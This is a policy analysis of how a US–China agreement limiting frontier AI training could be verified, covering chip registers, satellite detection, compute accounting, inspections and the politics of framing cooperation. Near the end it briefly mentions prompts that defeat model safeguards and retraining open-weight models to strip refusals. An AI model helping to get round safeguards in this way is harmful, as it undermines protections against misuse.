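Both governments would need new laws to collect this information. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report even safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary published after the September summit. China's rules go further by letting regulators inspect training data and algorithms. But those rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, as technology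 analyst Poe Zhao explained in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express. A company that trained a model only for its own use could fall outside them.

The declarations would also have to cover chips that companies rent abroad, where American and Chinese inspectors would have no right of entry unless the host country agreed.

### Watching from outside

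Each government can use its satellites to check the other's list of sites, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

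Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed the four smaller ones. A training run at the high threshold would use 40 MW, well above that size, while a run at the low threshold would use about one twenty-fifth of 10 MW.

Including smaller data centres also increases the number of places to check. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records would not narrow the search much, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as a small cluster. Ansari notes that even at large sites, inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone.

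The 10 MW figure comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. That range includes the 29,000 chips of the larger run, so outside monitoring gives only partial assurance even at the high threshold.

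A developer could also split the run across several sites. If 29 sites had 1,000 chips each, each site would draw about 1.4 MW, too little for the software to find it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case synchronising the sites only once every 38 minutes. Those models were small, with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. If it can, outside monitoring would become much weaker.

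### Records of what the chips did

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting for checking what the chips at a declared site have been computing. The operator logs every job, and verifiers rerun parts of some jobs in a data centre that both countries trust. If the results match the log, the verifiers count those hours of chip time as explained. They then assess whether the unexplained hours are enough for an undeclared training run.

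A site with 50,000 chips has 120 million chip-hours available in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million of them, so inspectors can rule one out once they have accounted for just over 51 million, or about 43 percent. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 0.69 million, so they would have to account for 99.4 percent of the site's chip-hours to rule it out, and a few lost logs could make that impossible.

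Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about low thresholds at known sites. They argue that the checks cover each chip individually and that, as a last resort, the operator can switch the whole site off. A shutdown would work in principle, but switching off a working data centre because of missing logs would be very expensive, and both governments would resist it.

One way to check a training log is to repeat part of the training. If the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, a checker can rerun the training between two copies to see whether the first leads to the second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes equipment that records everything passing between a group of chips and the outside world. The records can be analyzed later as evidence, but the equipment does not cover undeclared chips.

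Another option is to make large training runs impractical on chips meant for other uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and devices but would not need to read the company's code.

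### Visiting declared and hidden sites

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, check seals and cameras, and read the power meters. They can do some of this work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections, including tours in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established.

Inspectors learn much less from a visit about the computing itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. A visit is mainly useful for checking that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with the instruments.

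Suppose each side declares 50 sites and the other may inspect 18 of them a year, the number of visits New START allowed. If inspectors choose at random and never go to the same site twice in a year, they have a 36 percent chance of visiting a particular site in one year and a 74 percent chance of visiting it at least once in three years.

But a training run might last only 100 days. If inspectors spread their visits evenly, they would make about five in that time and have about a 10 percent chance of visiting the right site. Inspectors therefore depend on logs and meter readings that the operator cannot alter after the run ends. A low threshold would also add many small data centres to the list. With 500 declared sites, 18 visits a year would give each site a 3.6 percent chance of being inspected that year.

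Permanent inspectors could help at the largest sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). If the joint commission kept inspectors at the ten largest data centres, it could use all 18 visits for the other 40, and the chance of visiting any particular one of those would rise to 45 percent.

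These visits would not reach undeclared sites, so each government would also need the right to demand challenge inspections of suspected sites. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right and that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used it. The commission's founding text would have to make the duty to admit inspectors automatic, so that the host could not veto a visit.

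Inspectors would also need a reason to visit one building among thousands. People who work on a secret project may be the best source of leads. Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft, suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. He cites a US financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would be difficult to use between the two governments, because each would see the other's payments to its engineers as recruiting spies. Each government would more readily accept a channel it ran for its own citizens, but it could also suppress that channel more easily.

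### When the numbers do not match

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 30,000 chips says it uses them only to answer customers' questions. Over 100 days, the site's logs account for 90 percent of the chip time. The other 10 percent is equivalent to 3,000 chips running for the whole period, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too little for a training run at the high threshold, but ten times what a run at the low one would need. Ten sites with the same gap would together have enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the commission would have to add up the unexplained time across sites.

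Software that looks for undeclared training runs would raise many false alarms. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests where nobody tried to deceive it. Suppose it examines 1,000 computing jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training runs, and that it misses 5 percent of those runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the undeclared runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

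A working group should therefore investigate before anyone makes an accusation. It could ask the operator for an explanation within a fixed number of days, then compare the logs with the power readings, repeat a sample of the jobs and visit the site. Its report would state the facts both sides accept and give each side's account of any they dispute. The group might find a broken meter, a late declaration or a run that grew larger than the developer expected, or it might be unable to explain the gap.

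The operator could refuse to answer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. The commission would then not have to prove that a secret training run had taken place when the host had denied it access.

Even if the two governments disagreed about whether the evidence showed a violation, a good technical report would make it harder for the accused government to give a false explanation. The other government could also show the report to allies or to its own legislature.

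### How ready the methods are

Shih and colleagues, a group of 12 that includes Chinese and Western researchers, published the most recent joint work on these methods on November 24, 2026. They want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, governments could replace "develop AI safely," which is too vague to check, with "this site trained no model above 10²⁶ FLOP in March," which inspectors could test.

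They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. Judging by the names, oversight would cover audits, interviews and inspections; proof would cover repeating part of a training run or checking a cryptographic record; and infrastructure would cover measures built into the equipment, such as secure chips, meters and limits on connections. A commission could use all three at one site, with inspectors confirming the number of chips, proofs confirming what some of them did, and meters showing whether the totals agree.

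The nuclear laboratories' demonstration near Beijing offers some support for the paper's call for joint research, although it did not lead to mutual inspections. Shih and colleagues say the methods for AI vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with government and industry.

Other estimates show which methods are furthest along:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Ansari, 2026 | What it can miss |
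|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Possible within a year | Near-term | Chips that owners do not report |
| Site inspection | Possible now, with access | Deployable now | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute |
| Chips that report their location | At least two years for a secure version | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant version needs research | Chips whose secret key someone has copied |
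| Power readings and software that identifies training | Difficult against a state that cheats | Deployable where operators cooperate | Training disguised as other work |
| Repeating part of a training run | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Needs research | Work left out of the log |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Needs research | A hidden flaw in the device |

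The two assessments agree that simple methods are ready but that methods able to show what a chip has computed are not. Because both rely on many of the same earlier papers, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent findings would be. They differ more on how quickly the technology could be developed. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still listed such devices among methods without working prototypes. The earlier estimate assumed a serious effort, so the lack of a prototype does not necessarily show that it was wrong. Still, a commission should not plan around equipment that nobody has built.

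Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be present in enough chips. If work began in 2027, the counters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and 2035.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It found that governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that they could check some agreements with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues also think strong verification is possible with chip security features, two kinds of external device, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until research improves them. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they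 would work against a small and loyal team.

Baker and colleagues considered only the use of thousands of chips for several months. The 29,000-chip run is large enough to match that case, but the 290-chip run is too small, so their optimism does not apply to a threshold as low as MIRI's.

### Checks that could expose secrets

The strongest objection to such checks is that better ones reveal more secrets. An inspector who could see everything a data centre computed would also see the company's training methods and perhaps its military work. The risk of theft is greater than it was with missiles, because an inspector could not carry a warhead out of a base, but a spy with the right access could copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and leave with a working model. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible.

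A list of data centres would also be useful to an attacker. This is less of a concern for the largest sites, because satellite images and public records already show where many of them are, than for small or military ones.

One option is managed access, which lets inspectors check a single agreed fact while the host protects its secrets. The host could cover screens and labels, have its own staff handle the equipment and ban inspectors from bringing in electronic devices. The inspectors would count chips and read sealed meters without touching the computers.

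For the INF Treaty, experts developed a detector that told the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour, according to the same paper. But to check the rule considered here, inspectors would only need to establish how much computing a site has done, which is much closer to a physical measurement.

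Cryptography could protect secrets when inspectors need more information. An article in Lawfare describes a method in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data. The other party receives the result and proof that the first used the right program and data, but never sees the data. An American company could use this method to show Chinese inspectors that it had trained a model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without giving them its code.

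Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists further claims such tools might check, for example that training follows an agreed program. Amodo builds these tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them. The Oxford initiative says that the technique already works on a limited scale for less sensitive computing, but that the most sensitive work would need large investments in security. The versions Ansari reviewed could not cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run.

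Each country would also have to trust the device that did the checking. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing would be even more suspicious of an American device designed to report on Chinese data centres, and Washington would not install a Chinese one.

The two countries could build the equipment together to reduce this distrust. Their engineers would agree on an open design and make many identical copies. Each side would then take apart some copies, chosen at random, and install others. A country that hid a flaw in one device would risk the other side picking that device to take apart. The method would not catch a flaw in the shared design that neither side's engineers noticed.

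There is some support for starting this work soon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identified verification as an area that may suit joint research by rivals. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

These replies largely answer the objection for a high threshold, because inspectors would need only totals and could leave some chip time unexplained. They are less convincing for a low threshold, because inspectors would have to check nearly every job. They also would not persuade either military to open its most secret sites. But if the agreement exempted those sites, a single data centre there with 29,000 chips would be enough for an undeclared run.

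### Decisions for ministers and for technicians

Technicians should decide whether a meter is accurate, which jobs to repeat and how much chip time the logs account for. They should also estimate the error in each figure. Specialists from both countries can test the answers, so foreign ministers would add nothing by negotiating them.

Ministers would have to set the threshold and decide how much risk of an undetected training run to accept. Engineers can calculate that 18 visits give a 36 percent chance of reaching a site, but whether that is enough is a political choice. The 1963 dispute over three inspections or seven involved the same kind of choice. Ministers would also decide whether to include military sites, when a gap in the records amounts to a violation, and how to respond to violations.

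Some technical rules for counting operations change the limit itself. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second if they use less precise numbers. If the agreement counted two low-precision operations as one, a developer could do twice as many of them before having to declare the run. Specialists should write such rules, but ministers should know how each one affects the limit before they approve it.

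The governments could test the system before agreeing on a limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a 2023 case study, recommends building an early, incomplete version whose gaps governments could close quickly if they later wanted to. The United States and China could each begin with one civilian data centre that holds nothing sensitive. Inspectors could count its chips, read its meters and try to explain its logs, while the host's engineers tried to hide a practice training run.

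## The dispute over calling the cooperation non-adversarial

Supporters and critics of US–China cooperation on AI disagree about whether the two governments should present themselves as partners against a shared risk or as rivals who restrain each other. The wording has had little visible effect on whether they talk, but it matters more for what each expects of the other. Calling the cooperation non-adversarial would not remove the laws and suspicions that a joint commission would have to work around.

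### Beijing's formula

At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi Jinping said he and Donald Trump had established a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

In nuclear policy, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, but Xi applies the phrase to the whole US–China relationship. AI takes up one sentence of the Chinese account, which also covers trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan. A commission founded under this formula could therefore suffer if Beijing decided that American policy on Taiwan had violated its spirit.

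The formula also reflects a fear that Washington will use AI safety to hold China back. In July, Xi said AI must always stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster later warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times. Chinese officials probably take "fairness" to include freedom from controls that apply only to China.

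Trump has used warm language too, but he ties it to his relationship with Xi. According to The Straits Times, he told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, so a commission that depended on this friendship would be short-lived.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks, said the Americans "took the mandate seriously" while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", according to WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). But he also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take AI's risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly.

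The evidence on AI safety practice in China is mixed. Concordia AI, a research group, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The Korea Times noted that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. The rise in papers shows growing interest among researchers but is little evidence of how carefully companies test their models.

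### Graylin's case for going "beyond rivalry"

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, wants a more cooperative framing. His essay *Beyond Rivalry* explores how the United States and China could avoid a destructive race to build the most capable AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Alvin W. Graylin*. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS".

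In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition between the two countries real and the risks genuine. But he objects to a US strategy of developing AI as fast as possible while limiting China's access to chips as tightly as possible. That strategy rests on the assumption that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a permanent advantage.

Others question the motives behind talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that some of its promoters want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. It quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". These motives are a reason to check the promoters' claims carefully, but the claims could still be true, since a company can profit from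 a real race. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge collection of essays, disputes the arms-race metaphor itself.

An article in Lawfare goes much further than a change of language. It proposes that the two countries jointly run the world's best AI laboratory and obtain transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. Washington would have to share the lead it is trying to keep. A commission that exchanged warnings would require far less partnership.

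### Bessent's "no illusions"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent combines calls for cooperation with openly competitive language. In his November 10 speech, he said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, but he also wanted "a constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", The Straits Times reported. Xi also uses the words "constructive" and "reciprocity", but Bessent considers reciprocity compatible with chip controls, which Chinese officials object to.

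Two months earlier he had been blunter about the rivalry. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He also said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter".

Bessent still thinks rivals can make narrow agreements. Describing the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, he said keeping humans involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. He was presenting a result of his own negotiations, but the distinction is reasonable, because a country can want the best military AI without wanting it to start a war by itself.

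Some Chinese commentators answer in similar terms. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization accused Washington of militarising AI and said China would never allow any country to dominate the technology.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have produced close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA. In his view, talks are difficult because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks a dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

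The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a similar test in *The Trump–Xi Summit* before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Harding and Smith (2026) accepted limited cooperation if it served American interests and did not weaken national security. They wanted Trump to use the meeting to check whether China had kept earlier promises. Under this test, a commission would have to show regularly what the United States gained from it, whatever it was called.

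### Cooperation without trust

Several proposals avoid the argument about friendship. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks at home for its own security, regardless of what the other did. The two would also exchange some methods and learn about each other's safeguards.

Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, considers trust between the two governments "unrealistic and unnecessary". If Chinese officials say they test their models for a particular danger, the Americans cannot take their word for it, but they can ask detailed questions and judge whether the officials understand the problem. Good answers would help the Americans predict what China might do, even though they would not prove that China is running the tests.

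MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also wanted governments to build a common understanding of the risks before negotiating specific outcomes. They argued that Americans have a self-interested reason to care about Chinese safety, because a cyberattack that closed much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world economy as the Covid-19 pandemic did.

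Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agrees that practical steps do not need broad trust or "strategic alignment". In Hass and Chan's written interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, he says the two countries can keep competing vigorously while they reduce shared risks. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, likewise says that a new framing of the relationship "does not require abandoning competition". Unlike Sheehan, it expresses the hope that small exchanges will eventually rebuild a minimal level of trust.

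These positions are closer than the argument over labels suggests. Graylin accepts that competition exists, and McGuire accepts that talks can be useful. But this agreement extends only to dialogue. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, though he concedes that pursuing safety in parallel might not be enough. A commission that administered limits would need each government to restrain itself partly because the other had done so.

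### When restraint pays

A simple game illustrates the dispute. Each government chooses either to restrain its AI development or to race. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the government making the choice.

| Its choice | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose racing against a restrained rival yields 3, and let *p* be the probability that the other government restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would restrain itself if it were sure enough that the other would too.

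If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, the average value of racing becomes 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would match that only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is therefore always better, even for a government that is certain of the other's restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both showed restraint.

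Bessent's statement that China will not pause is a claim about *p*, which Graylin disputes. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter concerns the payoff of 0 for a country that holds back while its rival races. If that payoff were −10, restraint would make sense only if *p* were above about 92 percent, even in the milder game. An official who values winning alone at only 3 could therefore still refuse to slow down.

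Other arguments concern whether winning alone should be valued at 3 or 5. Center suggests that Beijing may see American worries about AI as a "window of an opportunity" to spread its own commercial models, which would make racing attractive to China. Bessent's belief that an American lead is the best defence would make racing attractive to the United States too. But people who fear loss of control think a racing country could be the victim of its own AI system, so they would value winning alone at less than 4.

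Lawfare argues that both countries would be better off calling off the race (a payoff of 4) than racing (2). This is true in both games, so even if the argument is right, it does not show that either government would pass up a chance to win alone. The two governments may also value that chance differently, and neither can measure it.

Friendly language does little to settle whether the cooperation is non-adversarial. A government that secretly planned to race would also have reason to talk about partnership, because it would want its rival to hold back, which would be worth 3 or 5 to it instead of 2.

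In the assurance game, reliable verification could raise each side's estimate of *p* above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, information alone is not enough, but the prospect of being caught can lower the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to resume racing so that both end up with 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from mutual cooperation when *d* is above one-third.

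The earlier cheating is detected, the less a restrained country loses by having trusted the other. If *d* is one-half, cheating yields 3.5, and restraint against a racer yields 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then the best choice once *p* reaches two-thirds, as in the assurance game. In the earlier example, inspectors had a 10 percent chance of visiting the right site during a 100-day run. If the chance of catching a run were also 10 percent, cheating would still yield 4.7. Late detection would help less than these figures imply, because the cheat would keep some of its lead.

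*Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* makes the related argument that the conditions a country would need to win the race would also support cooperation to prevent it. Sheehan's proposal mostly avoids the problem by starting with measures that are worth taking whatever the other side does. For example, a country benefits from testing its own models for dangerous abilities even if its rival doesn't test its models.

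### American rules that treat China as an adversary

A 2021 Commerce Department regulation lists China, including Hong Kong, as a "foreign adversary". The department can block or set conditions on purchases of information technology linked to a listed country. In January 2025 it used this power to restrict Chinese software and hardware in internet-connected cars.

The Commerce Department's listing of China as a foreign adversary does not forbid American officials to meet Chinese ones, so a commission could exist alongside it. The commission's equipment would be a greater problem. If inspectors wanted to install a Chinese-built meter in an American data centre, the department could treat it as the kind of technology the rules were written to keep out. The founding text would need to provide for an exemption, which the Secretary of State could not grant alone. Congress also named China as a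 foreign adversary in the 2024 law aimed at TikTok, so a president could not remove the label from all American law by editing the Commerce Department's list.

A White House memorandum uses the word "adversarial" for a different concern. Its term "adversarial distillation" refers to copying someone else's model through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often distill models they own.

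On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government may have known, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Bessent told a House committee that distilling was a "polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

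The agencies' accusation did not stop Bessent from meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng for AI talks 12 days later, but the suspicion behind it could limit joint testing. To test a model thoroughly, specialists have to send it many questions and study the answers, which is also how someone would copy it. A working group could cap the number of questions or let the host run the tests, though visitors would then learn less. Companies may not cooperate even with these limits. Semafor reported that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

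### Persuading Congress

Congress would have to approve a treaty and probably any enforceable limit on training. Its members do not divide neatly by party over talks with China. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported a dialogue in May 2026, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details. Semafor reported that Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

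Calling the commission a partnership would not answer Blumenthal's objection, and would give him reason to ask what China had done to deserve the word. He might more readily accept a body with rules written on the assumption that either side could cheat. The Cox report showed how quickly accusations of spying can turn Congress against an exchange, even one with strict controls.

Some members of Congress care more about the technology than about China. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Supporters of a commission might win her vote by describing it as a way to extend domestic limits to China. That argument would be less persuasive to members who mainly want to beat China.

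### Inspection without an accusation

Intrusive inspection seems to contradict a non-adversarial framing because it implies doubt about the other government's declarations. If Washington called China a partner and then asked to enter its data centres to count chips, Chinese officials could reply that partners should accept each other's word.

The contradiction is weaker when inspections are routine and equal. International inspectors regularly visit nuclear plants in Japan and Germany, two American allies, and nobody treats these visits as hostile. A joint commission could set the same number of visits for each country in advance, so that no single visit implied an accusation. Equal numbers would also fit Beijing's emphasis on fairness. Challenge inspections would be harder to present as non-adversarial, because one government has to name a site it suspects.

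History also suggests that adversaries can cooperate without changing what they call each other. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Washington and Moscow worked to prevent accidental nuclear escalation during the Cold War because both saw it as a disaster. The founding text of an AI commission could name the shared danger and list each side's duties without describing the wider relationship.

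### Public opinion

American public opinion leaves some room for this kind of arrangement. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2025, 33 percent of American adults called China an enemy, down from 42 percent a year earlier, and more than half called it a competitor. Politicians could therefore defend limited cooperation with a rival without convincing voters that China is a friend.

The two publics also see AI differently. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than China's population. If the difference is real, a commission focused on shared dangers may appeal more to Americans, while Chinese officials may prefer to describe it as a way to develop AI safely. Both surveys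 predate the 2026 summits, and neither asked about a joint commission.

### Subjects that rivals can share safely

In their research on cooperation between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues ask of each subject separately whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for joint work. A protocol could be as simple as an agreed form for reporting an incident.

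Regulatory experience is another fairly safe subject. China requires companies to register and test some models, and it has rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's administrative methods without copying its controls on speech. Officials could compare how they collect test results or revise technical standards while keeping the results secret.

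Information about misuse is more sensitive. Chan suggests sharing examples of harmful prompts, a model's outputs and the behaviour of suspected attackers, so that companies can recognise the same methods elsewhere. But a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on another, so a company would want to fix the weakness before its government passed the example on. Chan also proposes common, non-binding guidelines, because criminals could otherwise choose whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards.

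Safeguards can benefit both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would be safer if Chinese developers improved those refusals, particularly in open-weight models. The benefit is limited because a skilled user can often retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals.

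Tests for dangerous abilities are the hardest subject to share. Specialists who learn how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen may also learn how to build that ability. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to a model's capabilities. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can calculate such percentages precisely, so a working group would have to rely on specialists' judgement. If the two sides considered a technique too risky to exchange, they could still discuss which dangers they test for and how they decide a model is safe enough to release.
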